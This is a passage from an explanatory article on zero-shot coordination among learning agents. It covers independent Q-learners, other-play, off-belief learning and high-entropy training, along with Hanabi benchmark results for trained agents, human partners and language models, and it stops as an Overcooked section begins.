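|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Anyone who can see the table will want both players to choose A. The learning agents can't see it. They play over and over, and each keeps an estimate, Q, of what each of its own actions is worth. After taking action a and receiving reward r, an agent adjusts its estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a single result counts. This is a simple form of Q-learning. Claus and Boutilier call agents that use it in this way independent learners, because they take no account of what the partner did.

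Early in training both agents try everything, so each is in effect playing with a random partner. The actions then earn, on average:

| Action | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −5.7 | −7.7 |
| C | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Only C looks worth choosing, so both agents gradually settle on it and earn 5. They may not stay there, because both playing C isn't an equilibrium. If the column player keeps choosing C, the row player can get 6 by switching to B, and the column player can then get 7 by switching to B too. They stop improving at 7, because a player who tries A while the other plays B loses 30. If the partner is choosing between A and B, the row player should pick A only when the partner is at least 73 percent likely to do the same. A pair that stops experimenting early therefore stays at 5, while one that continues will probably end at 7 without learning how good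 A could be.

Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which observe the partner's choice and keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions. In a simple matching game, they did only slightly better than independent learners. They still chose their actions by averaging over how often the partner had chosen each action, and knowing that A with A gives a reward of 11 is of little use to an agent that expects its partner to choose B. The number of combinations also grows quickly as agents are added. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the example of seven agents with six actions each, where independent learners need a total of 42 estimates for each state, but there are 279,936 joint actions to estimate.

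The size of the penalty strongly affects which actions learners settle on. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, a pair gets 10 by matching on either of two good actions, 2 by matching on a safe one, k if the two pick different good actions, and 0 otherwise. With a partner who chooses at random, a good action earns (10 + k)/3 on average and the safe one 2/3, so the safe action looks better once k is below −8. At k = −100, learners were virtually certain to end up with 2.

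The usual remedy is to make the agents optimistic. An agent that judged each action by the best result it had ever produced would value A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5 or 6, so two such agents would both choose A. Claus and Boutilier proposed ways of exploring that favor optimism, and Matignon and colleagues compared several later optimistic algorithms. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate after a bad result, while hysteretic Q-learning lowers it with a smaller λ than it uses for good results.

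Optimism works poorly when rewards are noisy. In one variant of the climbing game, both players choosing B gives a reward of 14 half the time and 0 otherwise. The average is still 7, but a purely optimistic learner judges B by the 14 and prefers it to A.

Matignon and colleagues count five separate causes of trouble for independent learners:

- Penalties for a near miss can hide a good equilibrium, as they hide A with A (a "shadowed" equilibrium).
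- There may be several best outcomes that don't mix, like the two good actions in the penalty game.
- Teammates change their strategies as they learn.
- Chance affects the rewards, and an agent can't easily tell bad luck from a change in a teammate's behaviour.
- Teammates experiment. If each of n agents tries something unusual with probability ε, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 10 percent, that is 19 percent for a pair and 65 percent for a team of ten.

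A team can often overcome the second of these difficulties by luck. In Claus and Boutilier's matching game, which gave a reward of 10 for a match on either action and 0 otherwise, each pair of learners soon settled on the same action and did well. About half the pairs settled on each action, so if an agent from one pair had met an agent from another, they would have failed to match about half the time.

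### Nine good levers and one odd one

To measure that kind of failure, write π = (π¹, π²) for the joint strategy of one trained pair and ρ = (ρ¹, ρ²) for that of another. Let J be the expected sum of discounted rewards when two strategies play together. The self-play return of the first pair is

J_SP(π) = J(π¹, π²),

and the cross-play return of the two pairs is the average over both ways of mixing them, as in the lamp example earlier:

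J_XP(π, ρ) = ½[J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)].

In the matching game, J_SP is 10 for every trained pair, while J_XP is 10 for some combinations of pairs and 0 for others, averaging about 5. Ordinary training maximizes only J_SP, so it doesn't favor strategies that an unfamiliar partner could match.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players have no shared names or positions for telling the nine apart, so strangers who aim for 1 point have to choose among them at random. They match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points. If both pull the tenth lever instead, they get 0.9.

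Agents trained in self-play never end up with the odd lever, because any of the other nine earns more points once the pair has settled on it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, these agents earned 1 point with their training partners but almost always failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners.

The odd lever is a good choice only with a partner who also understands why to pull it. An agent that expected its partners to come from self-play training would do better with one of the other nine. But an agent needs little confidence that its partner will pull the odd lever to choose it. If a share p of possible partners would pull the odd lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine, the odd lever is better when 0.9p exceeds (1 − p)/9, or when p is above about 11 percent.

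### Training against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, makes agents find such options themselves. It relies on a game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9-point lever is not, because that changes the levers' rewards.

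Let Φ be the set of all symmetries, and let φ(π²) be the second agent's strategy after the relabelling φ. Other-play looks for the joint strategy with the highest value of

J_OP(π) = the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ.

Suppose that under π, both agents pull the third lever. After a random relabelling, the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so J_OP is 1/9. If they pull the odd lever instead, relabelling doesn't change their choice, and J_OP is 0.9. In Cat & Dog, relabelling reverses the lamp code half the time. This lowers the code's value from 10 to 0, so removing the wall becomes the best plan.

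The designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every practice game and otherwise trains it as usual. In the card game Hanabi, where the suits are interchangeable colours, one agent may see as red the cards that the other sees as blue. A code that depends on a particular colour then stops working, and cross-play scores rise considerably. But a code can still be arbitrary even if it treats all colours alike. Hu and colleagues found one agent that used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

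The method also needs someone to list the symmetries beforehand, which is easy for playing cards but hard for most other tasks. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes how to learn them by searching for relabellings that preserve the scores of well-trained teams. In Hanabi, agents trained with the learned relabellings coordinated well in cross-play. However, the relabellings are only approximate, and the search may miss some.

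### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best rule for designers who can agree on a training method but have no shared labels. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalized this claim in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and found that it is not always true.

In their version, every designer receives a copy of the same game with its own random labels. Each uses the agreed algorithm to train a whole team on that copy and keeps only one member. These agents then play the original game together. The "label-free coordination problem" is to find the algorithm that gives the highest expected score when all the designers use it.

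Other-play solves this problem only if a single strategy, or a set of compatible ones, maximises its objective. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game with two levers and two rounds in which this condition fails. A match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1, and each player sees the other's first choice before the second round. Players have to choose at random in the first round, and they choose at random again after a mismatch. After a match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch levers, and either plan guarantees a second match.

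Repeating and switching each have an expected score of 0.5 under other-play. But if a repeater and a switcher match in the first round, they always fail to match in the second, so their expected score is −0.5. If half of all training runs produce repeaters and half produce switchers, the average cross-play score is 0. The designers then face the same problem as in the driving game, except that they have to match on a rule instead of a side of the road.

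(With three equally good levers the tie would disappear. A matched pair that switched would have two levers to choose from, so repeating would be the only safe plan.)

Treutlein and colleagues fixed other-play by adding a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several teams and keeps the one that a shared scoring function ranks highest. Treutlein and colleagues use a neural network with random weights as the scoring function. They prove that this method is optimal for the label-free problem, but argue that its success reveals a flaw in the problem. Agreeing on a random network is as arbitrary as agreeing to drive on the left, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out such agreements.

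A tie-breaker can't always produce a sensible answer, either. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, one agent has an extra task in the final round, which is unrelated to matching levers but makes the two agents distinguishable. Under other-play, the agents use this difference after a mismatch to determine which one switches levers and which one stays. The extra task gives no hint about which agent should switch, though one could defend using it as a kind of focal point. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to randomise, but no optimal solution to the formal problem does so, because randomising scores lower by that problem's measure.

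Treutlein and colleagues propose an informal replacement, under which designers may share general ideas about training but not random seeds, parameters or code. "Repeat whatever worked" seems to be a general idea and a particular random network plainly isn't, but they accept that the line between what may and may not be shared is vague.

### Reading the past as if it were random

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, observe that agents misread strangers because the conclusions they draw from a partner's past actions are valid only for the partner they trained with. Off-belief learning controls those conclusions by fixing in advance how an agent interprets the past, rather than by using symmetries.

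The designer first picks a reference policy, π₀, which usually chooses at random. The new policy, π₁, is then built from the following steps at each decision:

1. The agent works out how likely each hidden situation is, given what it has observed, on the assumption that everyone followed π₀ until now.
2. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward from those situations if everyone follows π₁ from now on.
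3. It gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is that expected reward and T is a small positive number called the temperature. The lower T is, the more nearly the agent always takes the best action.

In Cat & Dog this can be done by hand, starting from the end. If the wall is still there, Bob assumes that Alice set the lamp at random, so he learns nothing about the animal from it. Guessing is worth 0 on average and quitting is worth 0.5, so he quits. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and guesses correctly. Alice can foresee all this, so she removes the wall, which earns the pair 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 0.5 for using the lamp and 1 for quitting herself.

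The separation of past from future is essential. A level-1 player in cognitive hierarchy theory assumes that its partner acts at random throughout. If Alice assumed this, she would have no reason to give up 5 points to inform a partner who guesses blindly, and she would quit for 1 point. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained on cognitive hierarchies quit at level 1 and adopted arbitrary lamp codes at higher levels.

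Hu and colleagues prove that π₁ is unique once the designer fixes π₀ and T, so in principle separate training runs can't produce incompatible agents. When π₀ is random, they call π₁ a grounded policy because it uses only the information that an action physically reveals. Under this policy, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green.

That is a severe restriction, since people often learn a lot from what a partner chose to do. Hu and colleagues relax it by repeating the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy to train a level-2 agent, and so on for higher levels. A level-2 agent that sees its partner pass up an apparently good move can infer that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Each level scores at least as well as the level below, apart from a small loss that depends on the temperature.

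Higher levels depend more on convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) reports that the measured convention gap for a set of Hanabi agents rises from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Training errors can also build up. In Cat & Dog, separate runs began to diverge at the higher levels, although in theory they should agree.

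The uniqueness proof covers only games in which players take turns. When players move simultaneously, as in the driving game, there are no earlier moves to interpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest converting such a game into one with turns, in which the second player can't see the first player's move. The solution is then unique, but not necessarily good. With a random reference policy, the second driver expects the first to choose either side with equal probability and so chooses at random, and the first driver may as well do the same.

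The same reasoning gives a bad result in the lever game. A player who thinks the partner chose at random among the ten levers expects 0.1 from a 1-point lever and 0.09 from the 0.9-point lever. At a low temperature, both players therefore spread their choices over the nine 1-point levers and earn 0.11 on average, compared with 0.9 under other-play. A reference policy with even a slight preference for one lever could solve the problem, but all the designers would have to use the same policy, so they would already be sharing a convention.

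Computing all this takes a lot of processing in a large game. Hanabi has too many hidden situations to list, so Hu and colleagues train a second neural network to predict the agent's hidden cards under the reference policy. They then sample a hand from those predictions, simulate the partner's next move and train the agent on the simulated result. The procedure needs a simulator that can start from any invented position, and both networks must be retrained at every level.

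### Keeping choices random during training

A method that needs less computation uses the entropy coefficient, α, a setting that most reinforcement learning programs already have. Designers often give agents a small reward for varying their choices, so that they don't stop exploring too soon, and α sets the size of that reward. The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p runs over the probabilities of the available actions.

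Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that raising α far above its usual value can make independently trained agents compatible. They explain why with this game, in which both players again receive the same payoff:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

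Self-play produces some pairs that always choose A and others that always choose B. Both kinds earn 2 with their own partners, but strangers drawn from a large population of these pairs average 0 when they play together. Choosing C guarantees 1.

With a low α, a slight lean towards A in one agent makes A more attractive to the other, and the two leans reinforce each other. Above a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2 in this game, the reward for variety is strong enough to prevent this, and A and B stay equally likely. Against such a partner, the 2s and −2s cancel out, so C has the highest value. At α = 1.2, C has a probability of about 44 percent, and A and B have about 28 percent each. The designer then removes the remaining randomness by making the trained agent always take its most probable action, so the agents choose C every time without having been told the game's symmetries.

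Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP has such a threshold. Above it, an idealised training process reaches the same joint strategy from any starting point, and that strategy respects all the game's symmetries. In an earlier version of the paper, they extended the proof to training with noisy estimates and steps of ordinary size, but they found a mistake in that part and withdrew it. The theorem now applies only to exact, continuous training with a separate setting for every possible history.

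The proof also requires that each choice be rewarded only for its own randomness, not for the randomness of later choices. Suppose that scoring 2 in the game above led to a bonus round with ten pointless actions. An agent that was also rewarded for later randomness would get more reward by reaching that round, which would give it a new reason to settle on A or B.

The results are strong in some games. In two-player Hanabi, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45 out of 25, with almost no loss in self-play score. One training run took more than 40 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 240 hours for six levels of off-belief learning.

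The method fails when the best plan for strangers depends on a partner who acts reliably. Forkel and colleagues tried two versions of Cat & Dog in which Alice can quit for 1 point. When removing the wall cost 3, the agents learned to remove it for a range of α values. When it cost 8, they didn't, although removing it would still have earned 2. If Bob always guesses, he has to be right more than 95 percent of the time before an 8-point wall is worth removing, compared with 70 percent for a 3-point wall. Training forces the agents to act partly at random, so Bob can't be that reliable, and Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, self-play and cross-play scores matched only when α was so high that the agents had stopped learning anything useful.

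### How much a cross-play score proves

Most of these results come from running one training program several times with different random seeds and pairing the resulting agents. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, describe good scores on this test as necessary but not sufficient. Agents that can't work with others from their own training program are unlikely to work with anyone else, but even agents that score well may share many accidental features, such as network design and settings.

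Forkel and colleagues' data show that such features can matter. Hanabi agents trained with different values of α were almost perfectly compatible only if the values were both high and close together. Agents whose networks had no memory needed a much higher α than those with memory. Two laboratories that agreed only to "use a lot of entropy" might therefore train agents that coordinate poorly with each other. Treutlein and colleagues thought researchers should study this situation. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) evaluates how robust zero-shot coordination algorithms are to changes in implementation.

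The number of pairings can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Four training runs yield six different pairs, but each run belongs to three of them, so one unusual run affects three results. Forkel and colleagues describe an error estimate that accounts for this overlap, but they used a simpler one for their main Hanabi comparison, partly to match earlier work and partly because more runs would have cost too much.

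A gap between self-play and cross-play can arise even when no conventions clash. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out in *OvercookedV2* that an unfamiliar partner can lead an agent into situations it never encountered in training, where it may fail.

Average scores also don't account for some partners being harder to help than others. Earning 40 points is a good result with a partner whose team can score at most 50, but 60 points is a poor result if the maximum is 200. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares an agent's score with that of another agent trained specifically for the same partner. It also generates test partners with a range of preferences, because partners trained by the same methods as the agent tend to resemble those it already knows.

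### Forming a convention during play

The safe plans in these games can waste points when the same partners play repeatedly. Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds of Cat & Dog and see the animal after each one. If Alice removes the wall every time, they earn 50 points. If she instead uses the lamp in the first round and Bob quits for half a point, both then know which animal went with which signal. They can keep that code for the other nine rounds and earn 90.5 points in total, without any prior agreement.

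A level-1 off-belief agent can't do this because it treats every past use of the lamp as random. A partner could signal "cat" the same way twenty times without teaching it anything. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that people commonly adapt to each other and introduce conventions as they play.

Other-play allows such learning if the agents have memory, because the code comes from shared experience and not from a label. The players in the two-round lever game did something similar when they repeated a successful choice. But they could just as well have switched, and Alice could likewise reverse the code after the first round, so the agents face the same tie that Treutlein and colleagues found.

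Gessler and colleagues designed some of their cooking tasks so that no convention fixed in advance would work with strangers, and the agents would have to develop one during the game. The training methods they tested, including other-play, did badly on these tasks. Chirra and colleagues later got much better cross-play scores on the same tasks by having language models write the agents' strategies as computer code.

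## Hanabi: inferring what a partner means from what it does

Much of the evidence on these training methods comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The players can tell one another very little, so they have to work out why a partner made a move.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card on a stack, up to 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

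- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a number and points out all of one teammate's cards that have it. This costs one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- **Discard a card.** The team gets a token back, but it may lose a card it needs. If both green 2s go, for example, no higher green card can ever score.
- **Play a card.** If the card comes next in its colour, it joins the stack. If it doesn't, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

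A team that loses its third life scores 0 under the published rules, although many researchers let it keep the points it had. Otherwise the game ends when all the stacks are complete, or when the deck has run out and each player has taken one last turn.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to reveal both the colour and the number of all 25 cards the team wants to play, so good players infer more from a hint than its literal content.

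### One hint, worked through

Bard and colleagues give an example with four players, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan. The red and blue stacks are empty, and the yellow stack has reached 2. Bob holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which is now useless. Carol holds a blue 1 and a red 2. It is Alice's turn.

If Alice tells Bob which of his cards are 1s, he won't know which one to play, and the yellow one would cost a life. So she points to his only red card and says "red". Bob can then reason as follows:

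1. Alice spent a scarce token on this card when she could have told Carol about the blue 1.
2. That makes sense if Bob can play the card now.
3. The red stack is empty, so the only red card he can play is a 1.
4. Alice named the colour and not the number, perhaps because he also holds a 1 that he shouldn't play.

Bob plays the red 1 and has also learned something about a card Alice never pointed to. Alice had to foresee this reasoning before choosing her hint.

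Some invented numbers show how much of the inference depends on Bob's view of Alice. Suppose the only other red card he can see is Carol's red 2. Three of the remaining nine red cards are 1s, so the literal hint gives him a one-third chance of holding one. Now suppose he thinks Alice would give this hint 80 percent of the time if the card were playable and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The chance that he holds a red 1 rises to

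(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.1) = 0.8.

A level-1 agent trained by off-belief learning would stay at one-third, because it treats Alice's choice of hint as random.

Experienced players use a more advanced move called the finesse. Alice tells Carol that her red 2 is a 2. The white stack stands at 1, so Carol will probably assume the card is the white 2 and try to play it. Bob sees that the card is red and that Carol is about to make a mistake. He concludes that Alice gave the hint because he must hold the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it just before Carol's turn, so she can then play her red 2. The move gets two cards played with one token, and it works only because Bob predicts Carol's false belief.

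These inferences fail if the partner reads hints differently. One agent that Bard and colleagues trained used colour hints to mean that the teammate could discard its fourth card. Another used them to show which card to play. If the second agent had given the first one Alice's hint, the first would probably have discarded its fourth card.

### Excellent teams and hopeless strangers

Bard and colleagues proposed Hanabi as a challenge in two parts: learning to play well as a fixed team, and playing well with unknown partners after seeing ten of their games. Researchers solved most of the first part quickly, at least for pairs. A learning agent called ACHA averaged 22.73 points in pairs after about 20 billion turns of practice, but only 16.80 in teams of five. BAD, an agent that tracks what each action reveals to everyone, reached 23.92 in pairs, and later agents passed 24.

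The second part was a different matter. When Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents from separate training runs, scores fell sharply, and some agents scored almost nothing with any stranger. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published averages for two-player games, including these:

| Agent | In self-play | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
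|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | No result |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | No result |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (hand-written rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The test conditions varied, so small differences in score mean little. But the gaps are large enough to show that a good score with unfamiliar agents doesn't guarantee a good score with people. Intentional AI was by far the weakest of these agents in self-play, yet it did nearly as well with people as other-play did. Its designers based its rules on principles of human conversation, such as being informative and relevant.

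### What human partners preferred

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 29 adults each played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The players did not know which was which. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

Participants' opinions of the two agents differed a great deal. They trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. Experienced players were especially negative about the other-play agent, while novices rated the two about equally. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them had totalled 57 points with the other-play agent and only 28 with SmartBot.

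One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Other-play prepares an agent for partners that also trained for zero-shot coordination, and people don't learn Hanabi that way. Some participants found the agent undemanding only because they had stopped trying to work with it. In a longer series of games, this loss of effort would probably start to affect the score too.

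*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a larger experiment with 241 people, which also found that the score was a poor guide to which agents people preferred. Better predictors included the variety of an agent's actions and its ability to team up with other AI agents.

### Wider ranges of partners

Most of these agents could play only with the number of teammates they had trained with. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) presents R3D2, an agent that avoids this limit by using a text description of the game. A small language model reads the position and each possible move, so an extra player only adds a few lines. R3D2 can play in teams of two to five players.

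Although R3D2 trained only in self-play, in two-player games it scored about as well with copies from other training runs as with itself. Sudhakar and colleagues think the text helps because positions that differ only in colour have almost identical descriptions. This gives the agent some of the benefit of other-play without a list of symmetries. When paired with partners trained by off-belief learning, R3D2 also did better than the comparison agents. In larger teams, its scores with unfamiliar partners fell further below its self-play scores but stayed above 15.

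None of this tests whether an agent can play with people. Because such tests are slow and expensive, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built artificial stand-ins for human players in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They first trained neural networks to imitate the moves in about 148,000 games from the website hanab.live. These networks played badly in unfamiliar positions, and in teams of three they lost all their lives in about 70 percent of games. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from human-like play, which cut that rate to under 1 percent.

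Entrants to the challenge get 3,079 of the human games to learn from. The stand-ins stay on a server, and each entrant registers in advance for a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to tune an agent to these particular partners. A team that loses its third life scores 0. The first averages included:

| Agent playing with the stand-ins | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| The stand-ins themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 |
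| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play training | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with a description of human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |

The best two-player entry used no human games, so researchers still have to find a good way to learn from a small sample of them. Other-play's median score in two-player games was 19, well above its average, because many games went well but others ended in 0.

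The stand-ins are only as representative as the games they were built from, which all follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies that one community of players uses. The two-player stand-ins chose the same move as the human 63 percent of the time, and the three-player ones about 43 percent. Several moves are often reasonable, so these figures don't rule out human-like play, but Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins with real people.

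Even the human standard is uncertain. The released two-player games average 23.37 points, with none below 13, while *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 for pairs on the same website. Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so finished games may overstate how well people play.

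### Language models

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies. Each model played ten fixed decks at each team size. The researchers supplied three levels of information:

- **Watson** gives the current position and what each player has heard directly about their own cards.
- **Sherlock** adds a list of the colours and numbers each card could still have, along with strategy advice and an instruction to work out probabilities.
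- **Mycroft** takes away the software's record of what each player knows. The model has to keep its own notes from turn to turn.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others less than 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18, with Grok-3-mini averaging 18.0 in teams of three when given the Sherlock information. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

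For comparison, Ramesh and colleagues list scores above 23 for the best specialised agents and roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. They list R3D2 at 20 or more in teams of two to four and about 18 in teams of five. The human scores come from 80,699 games that players logged on the website BoardGameGeek. By that measure, the best models played about as well as the lower quarter of people.

Mixed teams did not collapse as the early trained agents had. With the Mycroft set-up, teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. This may be because both models learned from human writing and had few conflicting private codes. But the test covered only one pair of models, which had the same instructions. Ramesh and colleagues also let failed teams keep their points, which would hide part of any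 collapse. Hayler and colleagues found that newer models can still follow conflicting conventions. In one game of Cat & Dog, Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. They report that the same kinds of failure persist in a simplified version of Hanabi.

Training on Hanabi greatly improved a small model's scores. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 by reinforcement learning on a language model's ratings of possible moves. With the Sherlock information, its average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3, within about 3 points of o4-mini's. Training it to imitate the games of stronger models had raised the average by only about a fifth. The imitating model had mostly learned basics, such as pointing out 1s early and then playing them, so gains like these needn't mean that a model understands its partners better.

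The reinforcement-trained model also improved somewhat outside Hanabi. In a guessing game, ten agents each name a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, so they can easily overshoot if they all correct at once. The model succeeded in 73 percent of games, up from 61 percent, and a repeat gave almost the same gain.

### One model, many scores

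DeepSeek-R1's Hanabi scores vary widely across several studies. It scored 6 points in two-player games on SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark, and 14.2 when Ramesh and colleagues tested it with a simple prompt. Both studies let failed teams keep their points, so the scoring rule can't explain the gap. The cause is hard to find because SPIN-Bench did not report how many games or which decks it used.

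Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, tested 14 models in teams of five. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 30 points, but on a scale of 100, which is only 7.5 out of 25. The results side by side are:

| Study | Players | Partners | DeepSeek-R1's average out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN-Bench | 2 | Copies | 6 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 2 | Copies | 14.2 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | 2 | Human stand-ins | 5.4, or 9.9 with conventions |
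| Dizdarević and colleagues | 3 | Human stand-ins | 14.4, or 14.6 with conventions |
| Liang and colleagues | 5 | Copies | 7.5 |

The scoring rule can affect a language model's Hanabi score as much as the prompt does. In a small test by Sudhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 lost all its lives in every game. It averaged 0 under the published rules, but 2 or 3 when it kept the points it had earned before losing. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the partners, the number of games and how lost games were scored.

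### What a Hanabi score mixes together

A player may lose points in Hanabi by forgetting an old hint as well as by misreading a new one. Bard and colleagues did not want to test memory, so their software reminds each player of earlier hints by default. The Mycroft set-up does test memory. On it, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than in the Sherlock set-up, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower. A large part of the difference between two models in Mycroft could therefore come from how well they take notes.

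Players also need to count cards. A player who knows a card is a green 3 or a green 4, and can see both green 3s, knows that it is a 4. The Sherlock list rules out possibilities based on hints, but the model still has to account for the cards it can see. A model may not use such a list even when given one. When Ramesh and colleagues removed the list from SPIN-Bench's prompt in a test on one deck with Grok-3-mini, the average score rose slightly, from 14.5 to 15.4.

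Hanabi players can coordinate almost entirely through conventions, without thinking about a partner's intentions. Bard and colleagues describe a program called HatBot that works this way. In a team of five, each player holds four cards and can play or discard any one of them, which gives eight possible moves apart from hints. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a player can name a colour or a number to any of four teammates. HatBot numbers the moves from 0 to 7 and does the same for the kinds of hint.

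Suppose the best moves for the four teammates are 3, 6, 1 and 4. They add up to 14, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, so HatBot gives hint number 6. The teammate who should make move 1 can see the other three hands and work out their moves, 3, 6 and 4. These add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5. That is 1 less than the hint number, so the missing move must be 1. All four teammates can work out their moves this way from the same hint, and its literal content hardly matters.

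HatBot averaged 22.56 points in teams of five. A related program, WTFWThat, averaged 24.89, higher than any of the learning agents that Bard and colleagues tested. Both would be useless to a partner who didn't know their code. Published human conventions are less extreme, but a model gains a similar advantage from having read about them. DeepSeek-R1's average score in two-player games with the human stand-ins nearly doubled when it received a description of the conventions, although it still scored 0 in at least half of its games.

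Liang and colleagues tried to measure theory of mind separately. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint. The receiver wrote its own interpretation. Another language model judged how well that interpretation matched the giver's reason (first-order theory of mind) and how well the giver's prediction matched the interpretation (second-order).

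Across the 14 models, the first-order ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the game score, and the second-order ratings 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's moves matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own. But with only 14 models, the plausible range is roughly 0.4 to 0.9 for the first correlation and 0.1 to 0.9 for the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Stronger models also tend to be better at everything, which would produce a correlation even if theory of mind contributed little. Llama-3.3-70B was apparently much better at explaining hints than at playing. It had one of the best second-order ratings and a respectable first-order one, but averaged the equivalent of 1.8 points out of 25.

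A more direct test would keep the hint the same and change the giver's other options. Bob trusted the hint "red" partly because Alice gave it instead of telling Carol about the blue 1. Suppose instead that Alice had no other useful hint to give, and Bob thinks she would then point to an unplayable red card 40 percent of the time. The chance that he holds a red 1 falls from 80 to 50 percent. A player who follows the rule "play the card that a colour hint singles out" would act the same way in both cases, while one who reasons about Alice's choices should be more cautious in the second.

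## Overcooked: dividing work in a shared kitchen

Hanabi hides information from its players, but in Overcooked both players can see the whole kitchen. The difficulty is sharing the work without getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) adapted the environment from a popular video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, and many researchers now use it to test whether AI agents can work with people.

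Two cooks move around a small grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or use whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both players the same reward of 20 points. There are five standard kitchens, or layouts:

| Layout | What the cooks face | Can one cook make and serve a soup alone? |
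|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | A small room where they easily block each other | Yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Separate rooms, one better placed for filling pots and the other for serving | Yes |
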